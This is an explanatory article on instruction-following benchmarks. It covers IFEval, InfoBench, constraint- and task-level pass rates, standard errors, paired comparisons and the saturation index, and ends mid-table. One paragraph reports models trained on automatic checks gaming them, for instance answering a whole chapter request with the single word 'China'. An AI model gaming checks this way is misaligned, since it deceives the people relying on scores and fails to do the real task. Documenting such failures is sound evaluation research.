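# Instruction-following benchmarks and why easy constraint sets fail to separate strong models

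## What an instruction-following benchmark measures

An instruction-following benchmark tests how reliably a language model meets the explicit requirements in a request. People usually specify more than content, such as a summary's length or the language and tone of a letter. Each such requirement is a *constraint*. The benchmark gives a model hundreds of requests that contain constraints and counts how many constraints its responses satisfy.

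### From a request to a score

Such a benchmark has five parts: the request, the constraints, the model's response, a check on each constraint, and a rule that turns the checks into a score. An invented example shows how they fit together. Suppose the manager of an apartment building asks a model for a notice telling tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday from nine until noon, and adds four constraints:

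- The notice has at most 40 words.
- The word "Tuesday" appears exactly twice.
- The tone is friendly.
- The notice tells tenants how to prepare.

A few lines of code can check the word limit and the count of "Tuesday". These are *verifiable constraints*, and checking them gives exact, reproducible results (*COMPLEXIF*; Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The tone and the advice are *judged constraints*, because somebody has to read the notice and decide whether it meets them. Expert readers are slow and expensive, so benchmarks with judged constraints usually rely on an *LLM judge*, a second language model that receives the response with a question about it and returns a verdict. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) asks the judge yes-or-no questions. In *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), the judge returns a whole number from 1 to 5, and the benchmark's code counts a 4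 or a 5 as a pass.

The wording of a constraint often determines whether a program can check it or a judge is needed. If the manager asked for the word "bucket" instead of advice on preparing, a program could check the notice, but it would also pass one that mentions a bucket and gives no advice. Judged constraints cover more of what people want, but their scores depend on the judge, which makes errors. The judge may also become unavailable, whereas a word counter from 2023 still gives the same results. OpenAI has retired the GPT-4 versions that served as the original judges for several benchmarks, so *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) had to use a newer model.

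Two models respond to the manager's request. Model A writes: "Hello neighbors! On Tuesday the water will be off from nine until noon while we replace a valve. Everything should be running again by lunch on Tuesday. Thank you for bearing with us!" Model B writes: "The water supply will cease on Tuesday from 09:00 to 12:00 for replacement of a valve. Tenants must store water for drinking and flushing before 09:00. Tenants must keep all taps closed during the work. Management accepts no liability for damage from taps left open."

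| Constraint | Checked by | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 40 words | program | pass (33 words) | fail (45 words) |
| "Tuesday" exactly twice | program | pass | fail (once) |
| Friendly tone | LLM judge | pass | fail |
| Tells tenants how to prepare | LLM judge | fail | pass |

The *constraint-level pass rate* is the share of individual constraints satisfied, which is 75% for model A and 25% for model B. The *task-level pass rate* is the share of tasks on which the response satisfies every constraint. It is zero for both models because each response misses at least one constraint, so only the constraint-level rate separates them.

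The share of constraints satisfied and the share of requests completed can rank two models in opposite orders, but only over more than one request, because a response that satisfies every constraint gets the highest possible score on both. Suppose two requests have four constraints each. Model A misses one constraint on each request, while model B misses three on the first and none on the second. Model A has then satisfied six of the eight constraints (75%) and model B five (62.5%), but model B has completed one request and model A has completed neither.

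The formulas show why. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the response to request $i$ satisfies constraint $j$ and 0 if it does not, for $m$ requests with $k$ constraints each. Then

$$\text{constraint-level} = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{task-level} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}.$$

The product equals 1 only if every factor does, so a single miss fails the whole task, and further misses on the same task don't lower the score. A model whose misses are concentrated in a few responses therefore has a higher task-level rate than a model with the same number of misses spread across more responses. With one constraint per request, the two rates are identical.

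Reversals of this kind occur with real models and can be large. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on prompts with one to twelve verifiable constraints. Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied every constraint on 39.4% of the prompts, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 31.6%. But Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied 55.6% of the individual constraints, compared with 42.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Vasileva attributes such differences to how strongly each model's failures cluster.

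Which rate matters more depends on the use. Vasileva considers the task-level rate the relevant one for deployed systems, where all the constraints have to hold together. That is right for a data file that another program must read, but too strict for the tenants' notice, which would still be of some use without the advice. *CFBench* (2024) compromises by sorting constraints into primary and secondary. A response that meets all the primary constraints scores 0.5 plus half the share of secondary constraints it meets, and it passes if its score is above 0.8, a threshold drawn from user feedback. On the full CFBench set, DeepSeek-V3 satisfied 89.0% of constraints and completed 64.8% of tasks; its rate under the priority rule was 74.0%.

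Some papers call the constraint-level pass rate the "soft" or "marginal" satisfaction rate, and the task-level pass rate the "hard" or "strict" rate. Some benchmarks calculate the constraint-level rate by pooling all their constraints, so a request with ten constraints counts ten times as much as a request with one. *CFBench* calculates the share of constraints satisfied within each request and then averages those shares, so every request counts equally.

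### IFEval

IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues presented in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), made program-checked constraints standard. *COLLIE* (2023) had reported constraint satisfaction rates for GPT-4 and four other models four months earlier, and *FollowBench* (2023), which adds constraints to a request one at a time, appeared within weeks of IFEval. But IFEval was simple to run and needed no judge, and *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, January 2026) still described it as the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

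Zhou and colleagues wanted to avoid human evaluation, which was expensive and hard to reproduce, and evaluation by a model, which could be wrong. They therefore left out constraints with unclear standards, such as "write with a funny tone", and kept only those a simple program can check. Their 25 constraint types, in nine groups, include a minimum or maximum number of words, keywords that must or must not appear, a set number of bullet points, a response entirely in lowercase, a response in JSON (a structured data format), and a ban on commas.

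The finished test has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints. The team appended randomly chosen constraints to simple base prompts. Random choice produces contradictions, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, so they used a language model to find and remove illogical prompts. They then had a model rephrase the remaining prompts so that familiarity with one wording would not raise scores. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand. According to the counts in *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), the test has 834 constraints in total, or about 1.5 per prompt.

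Even a simple check can fail a response that follows the instruction. Suppose a prompt requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts that sentence in bold. The asterisks that mark bold text break an exact match, so the program reports a failure. Zhou and colleagues therefore score every response in two ways. *Strict* scoring checks the response as written. *Loose* scoring also checks copies with the bold and italic markers, the first line (often "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, or any combination of these removed. Including the original, that makes eight versions, and the constraint counts as satisfied if any of them passes. Loose scoring can pass a response that breaks a constraint, since one that runs over a word limit may fit once its first line is gone, so the team treats it as a supplement to strict scoring.

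Strict and loose scoring, each at the level of constraints and of whole prompts, give four scores per model. In 2023 they were as follows:

| Model | Task-level, strict | Task-level, loose | Constraint-level, strict | Constraint-level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.89% | 79.30% | 83.57% | 85.37% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.07% | 46.95% | 55.76% | 59.11% |

The choice of score doesn't affect the order of the models when the gap is this wide, but it can when they are closely matched. In *STAIF* (2026), GPT-4.1 leads DeepSeek-V3.2 by 0.3 to 1.4 points on three of the four IFEval scores and trails on the fourth, 93.2% to 93.5%. If a paper reported only one of the four, either model could appear better, depending on the score chosen.

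### What the checks leave out

One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests a name, a location and a year, and sets a limit of 487 words. The program checks only the word limit, so a response that names the wrong builder, or none, can still pass. Likewise, a friendly notice that gave the tenants the wrong hours could satisfy all four of the manager's constraints. Constraint satisfaction is therefore distinct from both the correctness of the answer and the overall quality of the response, meaning how well it serves the person who asked.

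An extreme case comes from Goldstein and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding it when its replies passed automatic checks of the prompt's constraints. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appears more than four times. The model's entire reply was "China", and it received full marks. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) document similar behavior in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. Given a problem about the price of flowers and a list of required keywords, one of their trained models repeated the keywords in bold over and over instead of working on the problem. Their training raised the IFEval score of a version of Tülu 3 8B from 81.1 to 92.2, while its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

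These models were trained directly to pass the checks, so they show how far the two qualities can diverge rather than how far they usually do. The two diverge less in models without such training. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) attached one to three verifiable constraints to each of 420 math problems and graded the constraints and the final answers separately. Qwen3-14B satisfied all the constraints on 50.71% of the problems and gave the right answer on 64.29%. The larger Qwen3-32B satisfied all the constraints on only 43.81% but gave the right answer on 70.00%.

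Adding constraints can also make a model worse at the task itself. Qi and colleagues took problems that a model had already solved, wrote five constraints for each that the model's correct solution met, and posed the problems again with those constraints added, so the old solutions were still valid. GPT-4.1 mini satisfied 90.9% of the constraints on IFEval, but it solved only 50.8% of the coding problems it had solved before, a loss that counting satisfied constraints would not have revealed.

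The count is still useful, because a person who sets a word limit wants to know whether the model will keep to it, and a separate score for that is easier to interpret than one grade for everything. But it helps people choose between models only if it differs between them. In tests by Qi and colleagues, ten of 21 models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored between 90% and 94% on IFEval, although the average accuracy of those ten on math, question answering and code ranged from 54.8% to 69.0%. If one model passes 98 of 100 constraints and another passes 99, a slip or a lucky guess could account for the difference. One of the two may be far better at requests with many or difficult constraints, but a test with hardly any such requests is unlikely to show it.

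## What it means for a benchmark to separate two models

A benchmark separates two models when the difference between their scores is larger than chance could easily produce. If one model satisfies 98 of 100 constraints and another satisfies 99, the benchmark hasn't separated them, because chance alone typically moves such a gap by about 1.7 points. A benchmark's *discriminative power* is its ability to show a difference larger than its measurement error, so the first step in judging it is to calculate that error.

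### The error in one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's prompts as a random sample from a much larger set of possible prompts. A different sample would have produced a somewhat different score, and the *standard error* estimates the typical size of that variation. For a model that passes a share $s$ of $n$ independent prompts, it is

$$\text{SE}(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

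The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If researchers repeated the test with many new samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's pass rate on the larger set. A model that passes 95% of IFEval's 541 prompts has a standard error of 0.94 points and an interval from 93.2% to 96.8%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many prompts.

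The standard error also shrinks as the score approaches 100%. With 541 prompts, it is 2.15 points at a score of 50% and 0.43 points at 99%. But strong models don't become easier to separate, because the gaps between their scores shrink faster. Suppose one model fails twice as often as another. If they fail 5% and 10% of prompts, the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors once the test has about 210 prompts, but if they fail 1% and 2%, the test needs about 1,130.

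At exactly 100%, the formula gives an error of zero, which is wrong because a perfect score on a sample doesn't prove a perfect pass rate. In *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), four models (Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3) each answered all of the same 98 questions about Mexican regulations correctly. The paper uses the Wilson formula, which still works near 100%, and gets an interval of 96.2% to 100% for each model. On a larger test, one of them might fail one question in 30 and another none, but their scores on these 98 questions don't reveal any such difference.

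Some of the error comes from the models, which usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can pass a prompt on one run and fail it on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise and the variation due to the choice of prompts data noise. Averaging several responses to each prompt reduces only the prediction noise. Miller gives an example in which the chance of passing varies evenly from 0 to 100% across prompts. In that case, two responses per prompt reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

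### The error in a difference

When two models answer different prompts, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}.$$

If two models score 95% and 93% on 541 prompts, the standard errors of their scores are 0.94 and 1.10 points, and the standard error of the difference is 1.44 points. The 2-point gap is only 1.4 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

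Benchmarks normally give every model the same prompts, however, and models tend to find the same prompts hard. A *paired comparison* takes advantage of this by subtracting the results prompt by prompt. A prompt that both models pass, or both fail, gives a difference of zero, so only the disagreements count. If $b$ is the number of prompts that only model A passes and $c$ the number that only model B passes, then

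$$s_A - s_B = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{paired}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose model A passes 514 of the 541 prompts and model B passes 503. Their scores are the same in every row of this table, but their failures overlap to different degrees:

| Both fail | Only A passes | Only B passes | Standard error | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
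| 2 | 36 | 25 | 1.44 points | −0.8 to 4.9 points |
| 12 | 26 | 15 | 1.18 points | −0.3 to 4.3 points |
| 25 | 13 | 2 | 0.71 points | 0.6 to 3.4 points |

The first row roughly describes models whose failures are unrelated, where pairing gains nothing. In the last row, B also fails nearly everything that A fails, and a lead of 2 points is enough to separate them. Readers can't tell from the published scores alone which row applies, so Miller recommends that technical reports include the paired differences and their standard errors. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, pairing can let evaluators detect differences several times smaller.

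When the disagreements are few, researchers can use an exact test. If two models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. On another part of MexRegQA, Qwen3.6-27B got 110 of 111 questions right and Llama-4-Maverick got 104, and all six disagreements favored Qwen3.6-27B. The probability that six tosses all land the same way is 2/64, or 0.031, which is below the conventional limit of 0.05. gpt-oss-120b lost five disagreements and won none, which gives a probability of 2/32, or 0.062, above the limit. So this test can't separate two models that disagree on five prompts or fewer, however many prompts the benchmark has, because easy prompts that both models pass don't add disagreements.

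To plan a benchmark, its designers need to know how large a true difference between two models it would usually detect. Miller gives an example that assumes moderately correlated scores and no prediction noise. Detecting a true 3-point difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, then takes about 969 prompts, and Miller suggests at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. Under the same assumptions, IFEval's 541 prompts would detect a 4-point difference.

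### Several constraints in one prompt

The formulas so far assume that results are independent, but results for constraints on the same response are not. If a model misreads a request or its response breaks off early, several constraints are likely to fail together. IFEval's 834 constraints therefore provide less information than 834 separate prompts would, and treating them as independent makes the constraint-level pass rate look more precise than it is.

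Statisticians call such groups clusters, and Miller gives a standard error that accounts for them by adding up how strongly the results within each cluster vary together. If every prompt has $k$ constraints, and the results for two constraints in the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \text{SE} \times \sqrt{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

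If a model passes 90% of the constraints on a benchmark of 100 prompts with ten constraints each, its score has a standard error of 0.95 points when the 1,000 results are treated as independent. If results within the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 1.8 points. With a correlation of 1, the model passes or fails all ten constraints in a prompt together, and the standard error is 3.0 points, the same as for 100 prompts with one constraint each.

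The correction can be large. Miller calculated the clustered and simple errors for three tests with related questions, using results from Anthropic's models. The clustered error was 3.05 times the simple one for DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, 1.88 times for MGSM, which has the same math problems in several languages, and 1.10 times for the reading test RACE-H. The task-level pass rate avoids the problem within a prompt, because each prompt yields one result. It doesn't help when the prompts themselves are related, as in FollowBench, which has several prompts built from one request. Miller also gives a formula for comparing two models that combines pairing and clustering.

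None of these formulas covers errors by an LLM judge. Changing the judge model or the wording of its question could change many verdicts at once, and adding prompts to the benchmark doesn't remove that kind of error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that standard errors that ignored these choices were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included them in applications to safety and political ideology. Those tasks weren't instruction following, but benchmarks with judged constraints depend on the same choices.

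### From two models to a leaderboard

One way to measure how well a benchmark discriminates among a set of models is to count the pairs it separates. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced the benchmark Arena-Hard, defines "separability with confidence" as the percentage of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. This is stricter than testing the difference directly. With the standard errors from the example of 95% and 93%, the intervals stop overlapping at a gap of about 4.0 points, whereas the unpaired test requires 2.8.

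*Benchmark^2* (2026) proposes a different score. It is the standard deviation of the models' results divided by their mean, multiplied by the square root of the share of model pairs more than 2 points apart. The 2-point threshold is the same for every benchmark, even though 2 points is one item on a 50-item test and 100 items on a 5,000-item test. The score therefore measures how widely the results are spread, and it can be high for a small, noisy test that doesn't reliably separate any two models.

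### High scores, ceiling effects, saturation and stagnation

A benchmark can separate two models even when both score high. For example, scores of 99% and 96% on 5,000 prompts differ by almost ten standard errors. People often call a benchmark saturated based on high scores alone. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses the term both for scores above 90% and for a spread between contemporary models that approaches zero, but a benchmark can meet the first condition without the second.

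A ceiling effect occurs when the scores of several models, not just one, bunch up near the maximum because most items are too easy to reveal differences in skill. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can describe this pattern item by item. A benchmark with a ceiling effect may still separate the models if it has enough items to detect the small gaps that remain.

*Saturation* begins when a benchmark can no longer separate the top models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their performance is close to the highest level the benchmark allows. That level may be below 100%. If 3% of a benchmark's checks were faulty and failed every correct response, no model could exceed 97% by responding correctly.

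If the top models are tied but still far from the ceiling, the benchmark has *stagnated*. The models may share a weakness, or the test may be too small or too noisy to show which is better. A stagnated benchmark can become useful again when a new kind of model scores clearly higher than the rest. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example. On a saturated benchmark, scores have no room left to rise, but this alone doesn't show whether the models have mastered the skill.

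### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues wanted a measure that anyone could calculate from a public leaderboard. Their *saturation index* compares the best model's score, $s_1$, with that of the fifth-best, $s_5$. It first estimates the standard error of the gap between them:

$$\text{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary standard error for an unpaired comparison. The default is $\alpha = 0.5$, which replaces the number of items with its square root. The gap divided by its error gives $R$, and the index is

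$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}_\Delta}, \qquad S = \exp(-R^2).$$

If the first and fifth models have the same score, $R$ is 0 and $S$ is 1. As the gap grows relative to its error, $S$ falls toward 0. The team calls $S$ very low below 0.01, low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and very high from 0.9 upward.

The choice of $\alpha$, which has nothing to do with the models, can move the same five scores by three categories. Take a benchmark the size of IFEval, with 541 prompts, a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 93%. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the 541 prompts count as about 23, so the standard error is 7.0 points, $R$ is 0.29 and $S$ is 0.92, which is very high. With $\alpha = 1$, the standard error is 1.44 points, $R$ is 1.39 and $S$ is 0.15, which is low.

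Akhtar and colleagues chose an exponent of 0.5, which sets the effective sample size to the square root of $n$, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. Counting every item would give the largest benchmarks tiny errors and very low values of $S$. Using the square root makes the index more even across benchmarks, but it doesn't estimate the actual error. Clustering and judge error can justify an effective sample smaller than $n$, but they are unlikely to justify one as small as the square root in every case. With the default setting and a leader at 95%, the fifth model on IFEval would have to trail by about 20 points before the gap exceeded 1.96 standard errors. If all 541 prompts were counted, it would have to trail by only about 3 points.

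The paper's worked cases show the same sensitivity. The last column here applies the same formula to them with $\alpha = 1$:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | $S$ with α = 0.5 | $S$ with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
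| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

The benchmarks stay in the same order, but their saturation categories change, with LiveCodeBench going from high saturation to very low. Akhtar and colleagues found the same pattern in their sensitivity analysis of all 60 benchmarks. Changing $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1 left the ranking largely intact, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. Changing it to 0 gave a correlation of 0.88 and left 23.3% in the same category. Using the third-best model instead of the fifth gave a correlation of 0.92 and left 48.3% in the same category. They report that most of the moves were to a neighboring category. The index is therefore better suited to ranking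 benchmarks by saturation than to deciding whether any one of them is saturated.

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 doesn't make the categories reliable either. Chance alone puts some distance between the first and fifth models because they are the extremes of a ranking. If five equally good models were each tested on their own random sample of prompts, the average gap between first and fifth would be about 1.6 standard errors. That gap corresponds to an index of about 0.07, which is classed as "low" saturation. The paper's separate test of whether top models are tied is easier to interpret, because it only checks whether the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used that test on CORE-Bench, which measures how well AI agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and found the top five agents statistically tied on both versions it examined.

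The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. It measures how close the top scores are and takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index of the five worked cases, although its top models scored only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe that case as stagnation. Readers need the top score as well as the index to tell the two apart. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) recalculated the index from the study's published data and used it together with the top score.

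### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

To find out which benchmarks saturate, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Of the 190 benchmarks used in these reports, they kept those that appeared in at least five reports, tested only text, and had clear scoring and a reasonably current leaderboard. They then added widely cited benchmarks and others that filled gaps, such as multilingual tests, for a total of 60. For each benchmark, they recorded 14 properties, including its age, size, language and answer format, and whether its test data were public.

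With the default settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. That count is less reliable than the comparisons between benchmarks because the categories depend heavily on $\alpha$. It may also include benchmarks that have only stagnated.

In a regression on all the properties together, age and test-set size predicted saturation most consistently. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and larger ones less so. The team attributes the effect of age to developers repeatedly optimizing their models against the same fixed test and to its questions leaking into training data over the years. Citation counts, a sign of popularity, added little beyond age. The effect of size is partly built into the index, since a larger $n$ always gives a lower $S$ for the same five scores. Even so, more items reduce the error on any test and make smaller gaps detectable.

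Several features that designers expect to limit saturation showed no reliable effect. The 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as the 28 with multiple-choice or other closed answers. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also younger. According to the paper's abstract, expert curation slows saturation, but the benchmarks in that comparison also differed in age, and only age and size had consistent effects in the regression.

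The study also found no sign that private test data protected benchmarks from saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so it could hardly have detected an effect. If privacy cut the saturation rate from one in two to one in four, the expected number of saturated benchmarks among those four would fall from two to one, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

IFEval is the only one of the 60 benchmarks devoted to instruction following. Akhtar and colleagues plot its index in a chart but don't print the value. We can get an idea of its likely size from the ten models that Qi and colleagues found scored between 90% and 94%. With the default setting, any five of them would give an index above 0.7 (high). With $\alpha = 1$, five that span the whole range would give an index below 0.01 (very low).

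## InfoBench: splitting an instruction into yes-or-no requirements

IFEval includes only constraints that a short program can check. InfoBench, which Qin and colleagues released in 2024, also covers tone, content and other constraints that require judgment, by turning each one into a yes-or-no question for a judge. It has 500 instructions and 2,250 questions. About half of the instructions come from an older set that the team considered too simple for modern models, and the other half are new and harder. The team tested the same six models on both halves, so the scores show how performance changed when the constraints became harder and more numerous.

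### How the questions work

Qin and colleagues call a constraint a *requirement* and write one question for each. One instruction asks for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews. The judge decides whether the response is a questionnaire, whether it is meant for hotel guests, and whether it would help them write a review. Another instruction, which has eight questions, asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each labeled with a customer number, and then a two-sentence summary. If even one of the ten reviews runs to two sentences, the response fails the question about length.

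The questionnaire belongs to the *Easy Set*, whose 252 instructions come from Self-Instruct, a 2022 project that many later evaluations drew on. These instructions average 18 words and 2.74 requirements. The hotel reviews belong to the *Hard Set*, 248 new instructions from 72 subject areas, which average 59 words and 6.29 requirements. An expert in the subject wrote each instruction and its questions, and a second expert checked them. They kept an instruction only if both found it natural and its requirements clear.

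Qin and colleagues wrote the Hard Set mainly because the Easy Set's simple instructions did little to distinguish between modern models. They also found the Easy Set's constraints too uniform and many too subjective. For instance, people disagree about what makes a questionnaire "helpful".

The team sorted the requirements into five types:

| Type | Example | Easy Set | Hard Set |
|---|---|---|---|
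| Content | discuss the effects of climate change | 517 | 878 |
| Format | write a sonnet | 167 | 627 |
| Number | give three arguments | 8 | 411 |
| Style | use a respectful tone | 52 | 138 |
| Linguistic | write in Victorian English | 48 | 120 |

The columns add up to more than the 690 requirements in the Easy Set and the 1,560 in the Hard Set because one requirement can belong to as many as three types. The Hard Set differs from the Easy Set in the kinds of constraints as well as in how many each instruction has. The largest change is in number constraints, which rise from about 1% of requirements in the Easy Set to 26% in the Hard Set. All six models did worst on number and linguistic constraints.

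### The score and its partial credit

InfoBench's score is the *Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio*, or DRFR. If instruction $i$ has $m_i$ requirements, and $r_{ij}$ is 1 when the response meets requirement $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

This is a constraint-level pass rate that pools all the requirements, so long instructions count for more than short ones. It also gives full partial credit, because each requirement that a response meets adds the same amount to the score, whether or not the response meets the others. Suppose two models each respond to a short instruction with two requirements and a long one with eight:

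| | Short: met | Long: met | DRFR | Average of the two shares | Instructions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 of 2 | 4 of 8 | 60% | 75% | 1 |
| Model B | 0 of 2 | 7 of 8 | 70% | 44% | 0 |

Model B has the higher DRFR, although it completes neither instruction and fails the short one entirely. If both instructions counted equally, model A would be well ahead.

Partial credit can also hide how often strong models fail to do everything a user asked. *XIFBench* (2025), a multilingual benchmark that also checks each requirement separately, reports both the share of requirements a model meets and the share of instructions it follows in full. On the English instructions, GPT-4o met 93.6% of the requirements but followed only 76.9% of the instructions in full. Gemini 2.0 Flash met slightly fewer requirements (93.3%) but followed slightly more instructions in full (78.1%).

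### Weighting requirements by importance

DRFR treats all requirements as equally important. A response loses as much for addressing the wrong readers as for not being a questionnaire at all. Ziems, Zhang and Jiang (2024), in *TOWER*, propose giving more weight to the more important requirements. They have GPT-4 Turbo arrange the questions for each InfoBench instruction in a tree, with the basic requirements at the top and refinements below. A requirement at level $l$ gets a weight of $1/l$.

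An instruction might ask for a warm letter from a parent to a child. The requirement that the response be a letter is at level 1 and has a weight of 1. The requirements that it be warm and that it be suitable from a parent are at level 2 and have a weight of ½ each. A letter that is neither warm nor suitable from a parent meets one of the three requirements, so its DRFR is 33%, but it earns half of the total weight.

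To see whether the trees matched people's priorities, Ziems and colleagues asked four students to rank the requirements by importance. The students' rankings had an average correlation of 0.74 with one another, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The tree weights had an average correlation of 0.72 with the students' rankings, so they matched a student about as well as another student did. The correlation fell to 0.28 when GPT-4 Turbo instead rated each requirement's importance from 1 to 5, and to 0.13 when it ranked the requirements directly.

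The weights changed the order of the seven models that Ziems and colleagues tested. Llama 3 70B fell from second place under DRFR to fourth, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from fifth to third. The range of the top five scores grew from 4.0 to 8.0 points. The wider range doesn't prove that the weighted score separates models better, because that score relies more heavily on fewer requirements, which tends to increase its standard error. The paper gives no standard errors.

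Some evidence suggests that the weighted score is closer to what people want. Ziems and colleagues took the responses on which the two scores differed most and asked people which response was better. People agreed with the weighted score 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Checking the judges

Splitting an instruction into questions is only worthwhile if people answer the questions more consistently than they grade whole responses. Qin and colleagues tested this on 50 instructions, 25 from each set, with responses from five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude v1, Vicuna 13B and Alpaca 7B. Three experts in language processing first graded each response overall from 1 to 5, then answered its yes-or-no questions. For each instruction and pair of models, the team used each method separately to determine which response each expert preferred, or whether the two responses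 tied.

They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.28 for the overall grades and 0.53 for the questions, or "fair" and "moderate" agreement by the usual rule of thumb. It rose more on the Easy Set (by 0.30, from 0.24 to 0.54) than on the Hard Set (by 0.19, from 0.30 to 0.49), although the paper's introduction describes the questions' advantage as particularly clear on the Hard Set.

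The study favored the questions in two ways. The experts always answered them after reading and grading the responses. The questions also set out in advance what counted and gave every requirement the same weight, so the experts no longer had to decide how serious each failure was. That removes a source of disagreement, but people do care about some requirements more than others, as the students' rankings for TOWER show.

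Experts are too expensive to judge every new model, so the team tested two cheaper sources of answers: crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with three per task, and GPT-4. Both judged the five models' responses to the same 50 instructions. The team treated the majority answer of the three experts as correct, so the experts' accuracy is 100% by definition.

| Source | Cost | Time | Accuracy, Easy Set | Accuracy, Hard Set | Accuracy, overall |
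|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $1,416.00 | 24 hours | reference | reference | reference |
| Crowd workers | $187.50 | 36 hours | 90% | 81% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | $19.40 | 1 hour | 93% | 87% | 89% |

GPT-4 was more accurate than the crowd workers at about a tenth of their cost, and Qin and colleagues chose it as the judge for the full benchmark. It was less reliable at deciding which of two responses was better. Its answers led to the same result as the experts' (a win for either model or a tie) in 59% of the comparisons and to the opposite winner in 3%. In the remaining 38%, either GPT-4 or the experts found a tie where the other found a winner.

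Some of the disputed questions have no clear answer. On 30% to 40% of the questions, at least one expert dissented about two or more of the five models' responses. On the questions where the experts mostly agreed, the team found that GPT-4 made several kinds of real error. For example, it accepted a response as an eviction notice when the response only repeated the request for one, and it accepted a 17-character string as having 20 characters. Counting errors matter more on the Hard Set, which has 411 number constraints, than on the Easy Set, which has eight.

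GPT-4 answers the questions about a response in sequence, with its earlier answers in context. Qin and colleagues found that this worked better than asking all the questions at once or each one separately. However, a mistaken answer can influence the next one, which is another reason not to treat the 2,250 answers as independent measurements.

### The six models on the Easy and Hard Sets

Qin and colleagues ran the full benchmark on six models from 2023, with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge. They then repeated the judging with the November 2023 version, which was also one of the six models tested. All scores are DRFR percentages:

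| Model | Easy | Hard | Overall | Easy, second judge | Hard, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 90.1 | 89.1 | 89.4 | 85.7 | 85.4 |
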